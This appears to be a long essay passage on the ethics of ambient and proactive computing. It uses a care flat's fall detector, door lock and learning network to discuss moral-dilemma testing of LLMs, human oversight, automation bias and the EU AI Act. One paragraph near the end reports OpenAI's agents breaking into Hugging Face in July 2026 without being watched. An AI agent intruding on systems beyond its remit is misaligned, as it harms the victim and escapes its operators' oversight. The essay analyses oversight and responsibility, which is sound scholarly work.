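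LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls using moral dilemmas to test a machine's ethics a category mistake. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem while writing about abortion, to explain why people accept some actions that cause a death and reject others with the same result. The method is to vary a case until people's intuitions change, then ask what made the difference. Dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so a machine cannot show that it is ethical by finding one.

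When a moral question has no established answer, researchers have often used public opinion instead. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about unavoidable car crashes, collected nearly 40 million data points on whom people would spare. LaCroix objects that a car that agrees with these results has only matched average opinion, which may be morally wrong. He worries that a company could advertise such a car as ethical.

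Nallur answers that engineers need some objective test and will keep using dilemmas until somebody offers an alternative. This explains the practice but doesn't justify it. A driving examiner tests a learner on things that come up every day and have right answers, such as stopping at red lights and noticing cyclists, rather than asking whom she would run over. A tester in the care flat could similarly check that the door stays locked after the resident says she is fine.

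People can also approve explicit rules without having to judge dilemmas. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) accepts that disagreement over trolley cases is a problem for anyone trying to verify a machine's ethics, but points out that the people concerned can read an explicit ordering of values and "sign off" on it. A resident could approve "speak to me before opening the door" without having an opinion about trolleys. But her approval would not show that the rule works well when the loudspeaker is broken.

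A tester can sometimes detect a fault without knowing the right answer. If a machine rates waking the resident as worse than unlocking her door, its rating should stay the same when the tester mentions the door first.

### Moral judgement in language models

This kind of test is useful for large language models, which can respond to a moral problem even if nobody has written rules for it. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. If a model rates violation A worse than B and B worse than C, it should rate A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking of the three could explain its choices.

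Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking was consistent with each choice at least half the time. Only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, had a ranking that was consistent with each choice at least nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

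When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have stable and rather human priorities. For three of these four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. A care company that looked only at a model's average answers could therefore approve priorities that the model did not apply on any particular night.

The result has two important limits. People are also influenced by the order of options, and the models answered at once, without the step-by-step reasoning that current systems can use. Other research suggests that models may reach different conclusions when they reason first. But a device that has to act within a fraction of a second may have no time for such reasoning, so the quick answers are relevant to proactive networks.

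Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes that listed what a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had asked models for open-ended answers, and in a sample of 100 cases three leading models scored between 68% and 72%. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes instead, and these covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed.

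That is good evidence that the models can identify which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Four much smaller models did almost as well, covering 81% to 86%, yet their open-ended answers scored only 54% to 58%, so listing considerations is apparently the easier task. The two studies are compatible if a model can name both the burglar and the broken hip but weights them differently depending on which appears first.

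A model may also give good answers without having good reasons for them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports an argument by Julia Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. For a lock, this matters mainly because it helps predict how the lock will behave. An imitation that worked in every situation would keep the resident as safe as real moral reasoning would, but there is little reason to expect it to work in an unfamiliar one.

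Most tests also make the model's task easier. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tests for using prepared scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts, and for seldom checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. When the care flat's network receives a jolt from a wristband and silence from a bathroom, its first moral task is to recognise that this might be a dropped wristband. Smart-home benchmarks come a little closer to testing this. *SMH-Bench* (2026) describes several recent ones, which include invalid instructions, anomalies and safety problems. They are a better model for testing the flat's network than the trolley problem is.

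### Interfaces for occasional intervention

If nobody can write a complete set of limits, people need a way to step in when the limits are wrong. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) argue against asking people to watch the system constantly. Experience with airline pilots shows that people are bad at monitoring an automatic system for hours and then reacting in a crisis. There is also little point in watching a system that is doing what its user wants.

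They define an intervention as a user's action that diverts an automated system from its preset behaviour while it is running. It should be exceptional, quick to start and immediate in its effect. It differs from configuration, which changes what the system normally does. A driver who parks a car herself makes a correction every 100 to 500 milliseconds, but with a parking assistant she only chooses the space and starts the manoeuvre. An intervention lets her briefly take back finer control.

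Interventions often cause trouble when people forget to restore automatic operation afterwards. Schmidt and Herrmann report that truck drivers who turn off automatic distance braking and forget to turn it back on regularly cause accidents. They therefore recommend that interventions have a limited duration. For example, when the resident's grandchildren visit, she could press a button that pauses the fall detector until ten in the evening, when it restarts automatically.

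Their six principles are that the system should behave predictably, show when people can intervene, let them try interventions safely, make its actions easy to reverse, demand little attention and make clear who controls what. Some of these principles conflict. A loudspeaker that announced every adjustment to the heating would show the resident when she could intervene, but it would also demand a lot of her attention.

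Schmidt and Herrmann also suggest that designers can worry less about exceptions if users can correct the system. This is reasonable for a light with a motion sensor, since anyone left in the dark will notice and wave an arm, but not for the front door, because the person who could correct it is asleep.

### Meaningful human control

A person who has a button to press may still have little control, especially if she does not understand what she is approving. Opponents of autonomous weapons made this point by demanding "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely by setting out two conditions.

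The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to press a button when the machine acts. An airbag can meet both, since it inflates for the reason its designers intended and they understand how it works. Both conditions may go unmet even when an official approves a program's decisions all day, if the official doesn't understand them.

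The network that learned from ambulance crews' scores fails the tracking condition because it came to track the crews' convenience instead of the resident's need for rescue and security. The case of the cold bedroom fails the tracing condition because nobody understood how the three devices worked together. The account is less helpful about whose reasons should count. If the care company wants fewer complaints and the resident wants a locked door, a network can closely track the reasons of one but not the other.

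### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also relies on supervision. In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 papers related to the European Union's AI Act. They say a person who monitors the system and can step in is "on the loop", which is close to what Tennenhouse meant by "above". They also stress that a supervisor needs usable explanations, because she cannot correct an output she does not understand.

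Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

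These duties do not apply yet. For sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, they are now due to start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts, they are due to start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

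The Act might not apply to the care flat at all. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and the fixed threshold for falls is such a rule. A network that learned its threshold would be more likely to count as AI, but the high-risk requirements would apply only if it also belonged to one of the high-risk categories.

### Whether supervisors catch errors

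Article 14 will protect people only if supervisors notice mistakes, and experiments give reason to doubt that they will. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers detected about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring the engines was their only task. Apparently, volunteers who were busy with other tasks stopped checking the system when its reliability stayed constant.

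Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Although no one had to react within a fraction of a second, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

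A more recent trial tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Although they could also consult conventional sources, their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other doctors. The trial was small, and doctors may check more carefully with real patients. Still, it suggests that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, is not enough by itself.

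A supervisor therefore has an error rate, just as a sensor does. In a thousand flats, a system set to the lower threshold detects 1,900 falls a year, misses 100 and unlocks doors needlessly 12,000 times. Suppose an employee listens to each flat before the door opens. If she dismisses 5% of the detected falls and approves 10% of the false alarms, the company misses 195 falls and unlocks doors needlessly 1,200 times. With the higher threshold and nobody checking, it would miss 500 falls and unlock doors needlessly 1,000 times, so her work is worth paying for.

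But if she is tired and dismisses 25% of the real falls, the company misses 575 falls and does worse on both counts than it would have with the higher threshold and no employee. About six in seven of her alarms are false, so she may come to expect false alarms. The company could test her by mixing in recorded alarms with known answers, and it could give her other work between alarms only if that work did not lower her score.

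### The speeds at which supervision can work

People can supervise individual actions only when they have enough time to notice, judge and act. The boundaries below are rough and depend on how good the supervisor's information is.

| Time before the harm is irreversible | What a supervisor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about a second | Nothing about this action, though she can set limits beforehand and study records afterwards | An airbag |
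| Several seconds to a minute | Veto the action, if she is already alert and has one clear question to answer | The resident's thirty seconds |
| Several minutes to an hour | Look at the evidence and decide | A monitoring centre that listens before the ambulance arrives |
| Weeks or months | Notice a trend, if reviewing the records is somebody's job | The dose that made the resident drowsy |

For short delays, the designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. The care flat's network treats silence as a sign of injury and calls for help. That is sensible for a telephone call that somebody can cancel, but less sensible for the lock, because a person who doesn't answer at two in the morning is probably asleep.

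A nurse has months to correct the medicine schedule, but that time is wasted unless someone asks her to look at it again. The company could send her a monthly graph of how much the resident walks, which would show a slow decline much more clearly than a weekly visit does.

A limit in the machine can sometimes give a supervisor enough time to act, as the pause in trading did for buyers in 2010. Without a limit, the insulin pump might deliver a dangerous dose before anyone woke, but a maximum of 1 unit until somebody checks the reading gives a parent most of an hour to get up and test the girl's glucose. The clinic can then safely allow a somewhat higher maximum than for an adult living alone. Even with no change to the pump, that maximum may be too high if the parents go away for a weekend and leave her with a babysitter who sleeps through alarms.

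## Ethics that judges people and machines as one system

An inspector would find no fault with the girl's insulin pump, and the babysitter who sleeps through its alarms may be very good with children who have no pump. The danger comes from the combination, so a rule for users or a limit in the machine can easily fail to prevent it. Some philosophers have therefore stopped treating such cases as a person using a tool, and judge people and machines as one system.

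### Devices that shape what people want

In *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, Verbeek (2009) wrote about surroundings full of sensors that respond to people, and about devices designed to change how people behave. One of his examples is the FoodPhone, a mobile phone with which obese people photograph everything they eat and receive a calorie count. Another is a mirror that distorts a person's reflection to show what her recent habits may do to her health.

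People know when they are using a hammer, but Verbeek argued that smart surroundings merge with the background and can influence people who have not noticed them. It may also be unclear who the user is, since the same hospital system can change what patients, visitors, nurses and doctors do. Venter and colleagues had run into this difficulty when they used "user" both for the person who commands a computer and for the person it may hurt. Verbeek's remedy was to redefine agency, freedom and responsibility.

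Agency, the capacity to act, normally requires intentions, and Verbeek agreed that devices have none in the usual sense because they are not conscious. But the Latin *intendere* means to give direction, and devices do direct what people do. A driver who sees fuel consumption displayed on a gauge may change gear earlier. Verbeek attributed the earlier gear change to the driver and the gauge together, and held that whoever acts is a hybrid of human and technology. Similarly, when an alarm in a nursing home signals that somebody may have fallen out of bed, a nurse still decides whether to look in the room, but she would not have faced that decision without the alarm.

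Verbeek, following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, defined freedom as a person's ability to develop a relation to whatever influences her, whereas people often think of it as the absence of interference. She has to understand how a device affects her before she can work out how to live with it. His evidence was a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, where a system in people's cars stopped them from exceeding the local speed limit. Most of the drivers came to find the restriction comfortable and enjoyed driving more calmly.

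A person can like a restriction without being free, though, as prisoners can come to like a quiet routine. The definition is more convincing when the person can examine an influence and change it. The resident of the care flat can do this with the dispenser that gets her up at seven, because she has every morning to think about it. She has only a fraction of a second before the lock opens, so she would have to develop a relation to it beforehand, much as standing consent requires.

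Verbeek also distinguished causing an event from being morally responsible for it. People usually think moral responsibility requires acting freely and knowingly. If devices help form a person's intentions, neither she nor the device is the ultimate cause of what she does, and the device cannot be held accountable. He therefore asked users to take responsibility for how they let technology affect them, and designers to take responsibility for the influence they build in, including side effects they could have anticipated.

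The care company makes a decision of this kind when it designs the app on the daughter's phone. Verbeek warned that a fall alarm may leave older people with less attention from their carers. Suppose the app shows a green tick every morning, and the daughter cuts her visits from three a week to two. Her mother loses 52 visits a year, yet nobody has broken a commandment for computer users. A designer who followed Verbeek would treat the tick as part of the daughter's decision to visit less. The designer could replace it with "No fall detected", a narrower claim, and compare how often relatives visit with each version.

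She might also add the date of the last visit. But this would build in a standard for how often a good daughter visits, and Verbeek thought designers should make such standards explicit. He did not want designers to decide alone where technology affects how people want to live, and called for democratic procedures. A regulator could start by making the company publish which behaviour it wants its messages to encourage.

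### An airliner and three warships

A naval disaster shows why this account is attractive and why it worries people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the crews of two other warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they thought its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they lacked.

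Aegis's reputation influenced these captains, although the decision to fire was made on another ship. Rules for Aegis operators would not have helped them, and an account that treats people and machines as one system describes their situation well. But it also lets a captain start excusing himself by saying his judgement was partly the machine's.

Verbeek replied that people who share responsibility with technology can still take it at definite points. A captain can ask why he trusts another ship's computer more than his own crew, and the navy can train captains to ask. This is good advice for the future, but it is less useful to an inquiry that has to decide how much each person was to blame, because Verbeek gives no way to measure that.

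Verbeek also discussed a fear that devices which steer behaviour would make people morally lazy and turn democracy into technocracy. He answered that people never choose in isolation from technology. Wide roads and fast cars already tempt drivers to speed, so he considered it immoral to refuse to deal with such influences responsibly.

He gave ethics the modest role of accompanying the development of technology and providing designers, users and policymakers with a vocabulary for assessing it. That is his answer if someone complains that he describes the influence without saying what to do about it. The vocabulary lets the care company see that its app affects visiting, but the company still has to decide how many visits are enough.

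Swift (2007) gives a more definite rule in *Locating 'Agency' Within Ubiquitous Computing Systems*, which also concerns the care of older people. Swift wanted computers to support abilities that have weakened and to leave alone those that a person still has and values. Under this rule, a resident who can no longer get up from the floor but still sorts her own pills should have a fall detector and continue to sort the pills herself.

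Swift also distinguished three ways a program can affect a person's agency. It can supplement her decisions, supplant them under instructions from people, or supersede her by acting without her knowledge. A monthly graph of how much the resident walks supplements her judgement. The lock supplants it if she has agreed to the door rule, and supersedes it if she has never heard of the rule. The lock moves the same way in both cases, so an engineer could not tell which case applied by examining the lock.

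### Moral agents without minds

Verbeek did not think a device could be morally responsible by itself, and neither did Floridi and Sanders (2004). But in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they argued that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They considered only how a system behaves at a chosen "level of abstraction", meaning a particular set of features to observe. At that level, an agent must meet three conditions.

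- Interactivity means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- "Autonomy", in their technical sense, means that it can change its state without a stimulus. This has nothing to do with a person's right to govern her own life.
- Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Here, "interactive" describes anything that affects and is affected by its surroundings. The word usually describes a computer that waits for a person's command, but in this broader sense a jolt to a wristband counts as much as a typed instruction, and a proactive network can be interactive while everyone in the building is asleep.

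The table applies the test to the care flat.

| What one describes as the system | Responds to a stimulus? | Changes state unprompted? | Changes its own rules? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The front-door lock | Yes, it opens on a signal | No | No | No |
| The network with a fixed threshold | Yes, a jolt can set it off | Yes, it releases medicine by its own clock | No | No |
| The network that learns from ambulance crews' scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, its threshold moves | Yes |
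| The care company with its staff and network | Yes | Yes | Yes, a manager can rewrite them | Yes |

Whether the learning network is adaptable, and so whether it can be an agent, depends on who is describing it. The resident notices that a dropped book now opens her door, which it did not do last year, so for her the rules have changed. The programmer can see the learning software, where one unchanging rule moves the threshold, a stored number, towards whatever earns better scores. At the programmer's level of description, the network is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

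*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) also uses these levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It asks whether a program that changes itself could become so independent that its designer is no longer responsible for it. In the case of the flat, the programmer could hardly claim that the program had become so independent, since she wrote the rule that moved the threshold.

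### When a network counts as good or evil

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a limit set on the observable features of a system's actions. An agent is good if all its actions respect the limit, and evil if any action violates it. They thought this view was especially informative for software, where the observations are often numbers.

Suppose the limit is that the front door must lock again within half an hour unless somebody has arrived. The network unlocks each door 14 times a year, and one unlocking in a thousand breaks the limit. The chance of a year without a violation is then:

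chance = 0.999ⁿ

where *n* is the number of unlockings. For one flat, *n* is 14 and the chance is about 98.6%. For a thousand flats together, *n* is 14,000 and the chance is less than one in a million. The same equipment is therefore good in almost every flat and, if one describes all the flats as a single agent, almost certainly evil. A regulator would do better to limit how often violations happen, for example to 20 a year across the thousand flats.

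It sounds strange to call a lock evil, and Floridi and Sanders make this easier to accept by separating accountability from responsibility. A system is accountable if it is a source of good or harm, so that people can hold its behaviour to a standard. To be responsible, it would also have to deserve praise or blame. If a guide dog leads its owner into traffic, the trainer takes it out of service without thinking it wicked. (Floridi and Sanders were willing to count animals as moral agents too.)

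This separation helps people decide when to take a network out of service, a decision that user-centred ethics misses. The learning network has begun to open the door whenever a book falls, and nobody has misused it. On Floridi and Sanders's view, the company or a regulator can set a limit in advance and suspend the learning as soon as the network exceeds it, before anybody has established who was at fault. Aviation authorities did something similar with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in late 2018 and early 2019. They grounded the aircraft after the second crash without waiting for anyone to divide the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists design, human error, training and organisational culture among the causes of the crashes.

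The same analysis can be applied to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. To an outsider, OpenAI's agents would probably have passed the test, because they responded to what they found, continued without a person's instructions and seemed able to change their methods. An engineer who knew that the underlying model was fixed might have disagreed. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI connected its agents with it. In those four days, Hugging Face could judge the intruders' behaviour harmful and block it, whoever was responsible. But blocking them would not have explained why OpenAI was not watching its agents more closely.

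### Whether the word "agent" lets people off

Critics doubt that an agent can be accountable without being responsible. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* treats the two as the same, and holds that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. Brey (2014) reports that definitions of a moral agent tend to include moral responsibility. If the critics are right, people who call the network a moral agent also give it some of the blame, and the engineer may then claim to deserve less. Deborah Johnson, who had described computers as surrogate agents, and Keith Miller responded to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008).

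Floridi and Sanders treated the machine as a moral agent without any responsibility, so it cannot relieve people of theirs. They admitted that the main drawback was having to extend the class of moral agents to include machines.

This reasoning seems sound, but companies do not always speak so carefully. If a care company announced that "our investigation found the network accountable", it would be using "accountable" as Floridi and Sanders do, but most readers would still conclude that no person was to blame. A regulator who adopts this usage should therefore require a named person to explain each suspension and approve the restart.

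In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) replied to people who find such ideas counterintuitive. He wrote that they accept that the earth spins at about 1,040 miles an hour and that whales are not fish, but dismiss any ethical idea that offends intuition as silly or immoral. The comparison is not very persuasive, because astronomers can measure the earth's rotation, but no measurement would show whether a door lock is a moral agent.

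Floridi's better argument is that the world has moved towards systems made up of many agents, and that governments, companies and other groups probably account for more moral agency than millions of individuals do. This is a good reason to judge the care company as a whole, but a weaker reason to judge the learning network by itself, because the company, unlike the network, contains people who can explain a decision and be ashamed of it.

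The account also gives little help in choosing the limit. If the company allowed doors to stay open for six hours, a network that never exceeded six hours would count as good. Floridi's book names codes of ethics as a concrete application of the theory, which suggests that he would expect the limit to come from a code. But the ACM code left that question open, so the care company would still have to answer it, though it would at least know that the limit must be measurable.

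### Starting from the flat instead of the device

The cold bedroom is an awkward case for Floridi and Sanders, who require an agent to be adaptable. The air monitor, the window motor and the heating followed fixed rules, so together they do not count as an agent, even though they nearly froze somebody. If the description also includes the daughter, the landlord and the care company, who can add and replace devices, the whole system does count as an agent, but most of it is no longer a machine.

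Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, proposed starting from this wider description. He compared computer ethics with the newer ethics of AI and found that both have the weakness of concentrating on a piece of technology, which few other branches of applied ethics do. Medical ethics, for example, is about caring for patients, and there is no separate ethics of stethoscopes. Stahl argued that ethical problems result from how people use technology in organisations and societies, so the same device can cause different problems in different places, though he did not think technology was neutral.

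Stahl suggested an "ethics of digital ecosystems". Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used the metaphor of an ecosystem to describe how technologies fit into the economy. He noted that this research had paid very little attention to ethics, and he wanted to combine the two. In the care flat, the ecosystem would include the devices, the firms that make and run them, the resident and her visitors, the monitoring staff, the lease and the law.

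One advantage of Stahl's approach is that it depends much less on the definition of AI. European law might not cover the fall detector, because its fixed threshold is a rule written by people. A regulator who started by asking what happens in the flat at night would examine the detector whether or not it counted as AI.

The regulator would also have to decide whether somebody must approve a new device before it joins the others, which rules for computer users don't cover. The daughter did nothing wrong when she bought an air monitor. On Stahl's approach, the regulator could look for a remedy anywhere in the ecosystem. She could make the care company test the flat again after each new device is added, or make manufacturers state when their devices will refuse a command.

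The simplest remedy might be to require landlords to have the heating come on below 14 degrees, even if a window is open. On the night in question, the radiator would have come on at about twenty past four. The landlord would have wasted some heat, and the resident would probably have been much less cold at seven.

If everyone in the ecosystem helps to cause a harm, each can blame the others, which makes the problem of many hands worse. Stahl replies that efforts to build ethics into the design of a device remain valid under a wider view, which adds regulation, legislation, democratic participation and public debate. The engineer therefore keeps her duties, and the landlord and the legislator acquire some too. This is a fair answer, provided that somebody writes the new duties down.

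It is also hard to know where an ecosystem ends. Stahl said that an ethical analysis would have to define the system's boundaries. Where they are drawn affects how much work the analysis takes. Twelve people, firms and devices can form 66 pairs, any of which might interact badly. If the regulator also includes the insurer, the ambulance service and the telephone company, there are 105 pairs. If she leaves out the insurer to save time, she may not notice that the resident would lose her insurance by switching the network off, a possibility that Swift described as a nightmare.

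Stahl's proposal could be criticized for describing more than it guides, and he presented it as preparation for a debate that had hardly begun. He wanted detailed observation of how people develop and use technology, as a basis for judging the consequences. Stahl, Eden and colleagues had already noted in *From computer ethics to responsible research and innovation in ICT* (2014) that conceptual work dominates computer ethics. They recommended a broader approach to governing research and innovation, with more attention to what society needs.

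Observation can serve as guidance if it comes before the rules. A manufacturer testing its own device was unlikely to find the danger in the cold bedroom. A researcher who spent one January night there would have seen that the bed was beside the window and, by three in the morning, felt how cold the room was.
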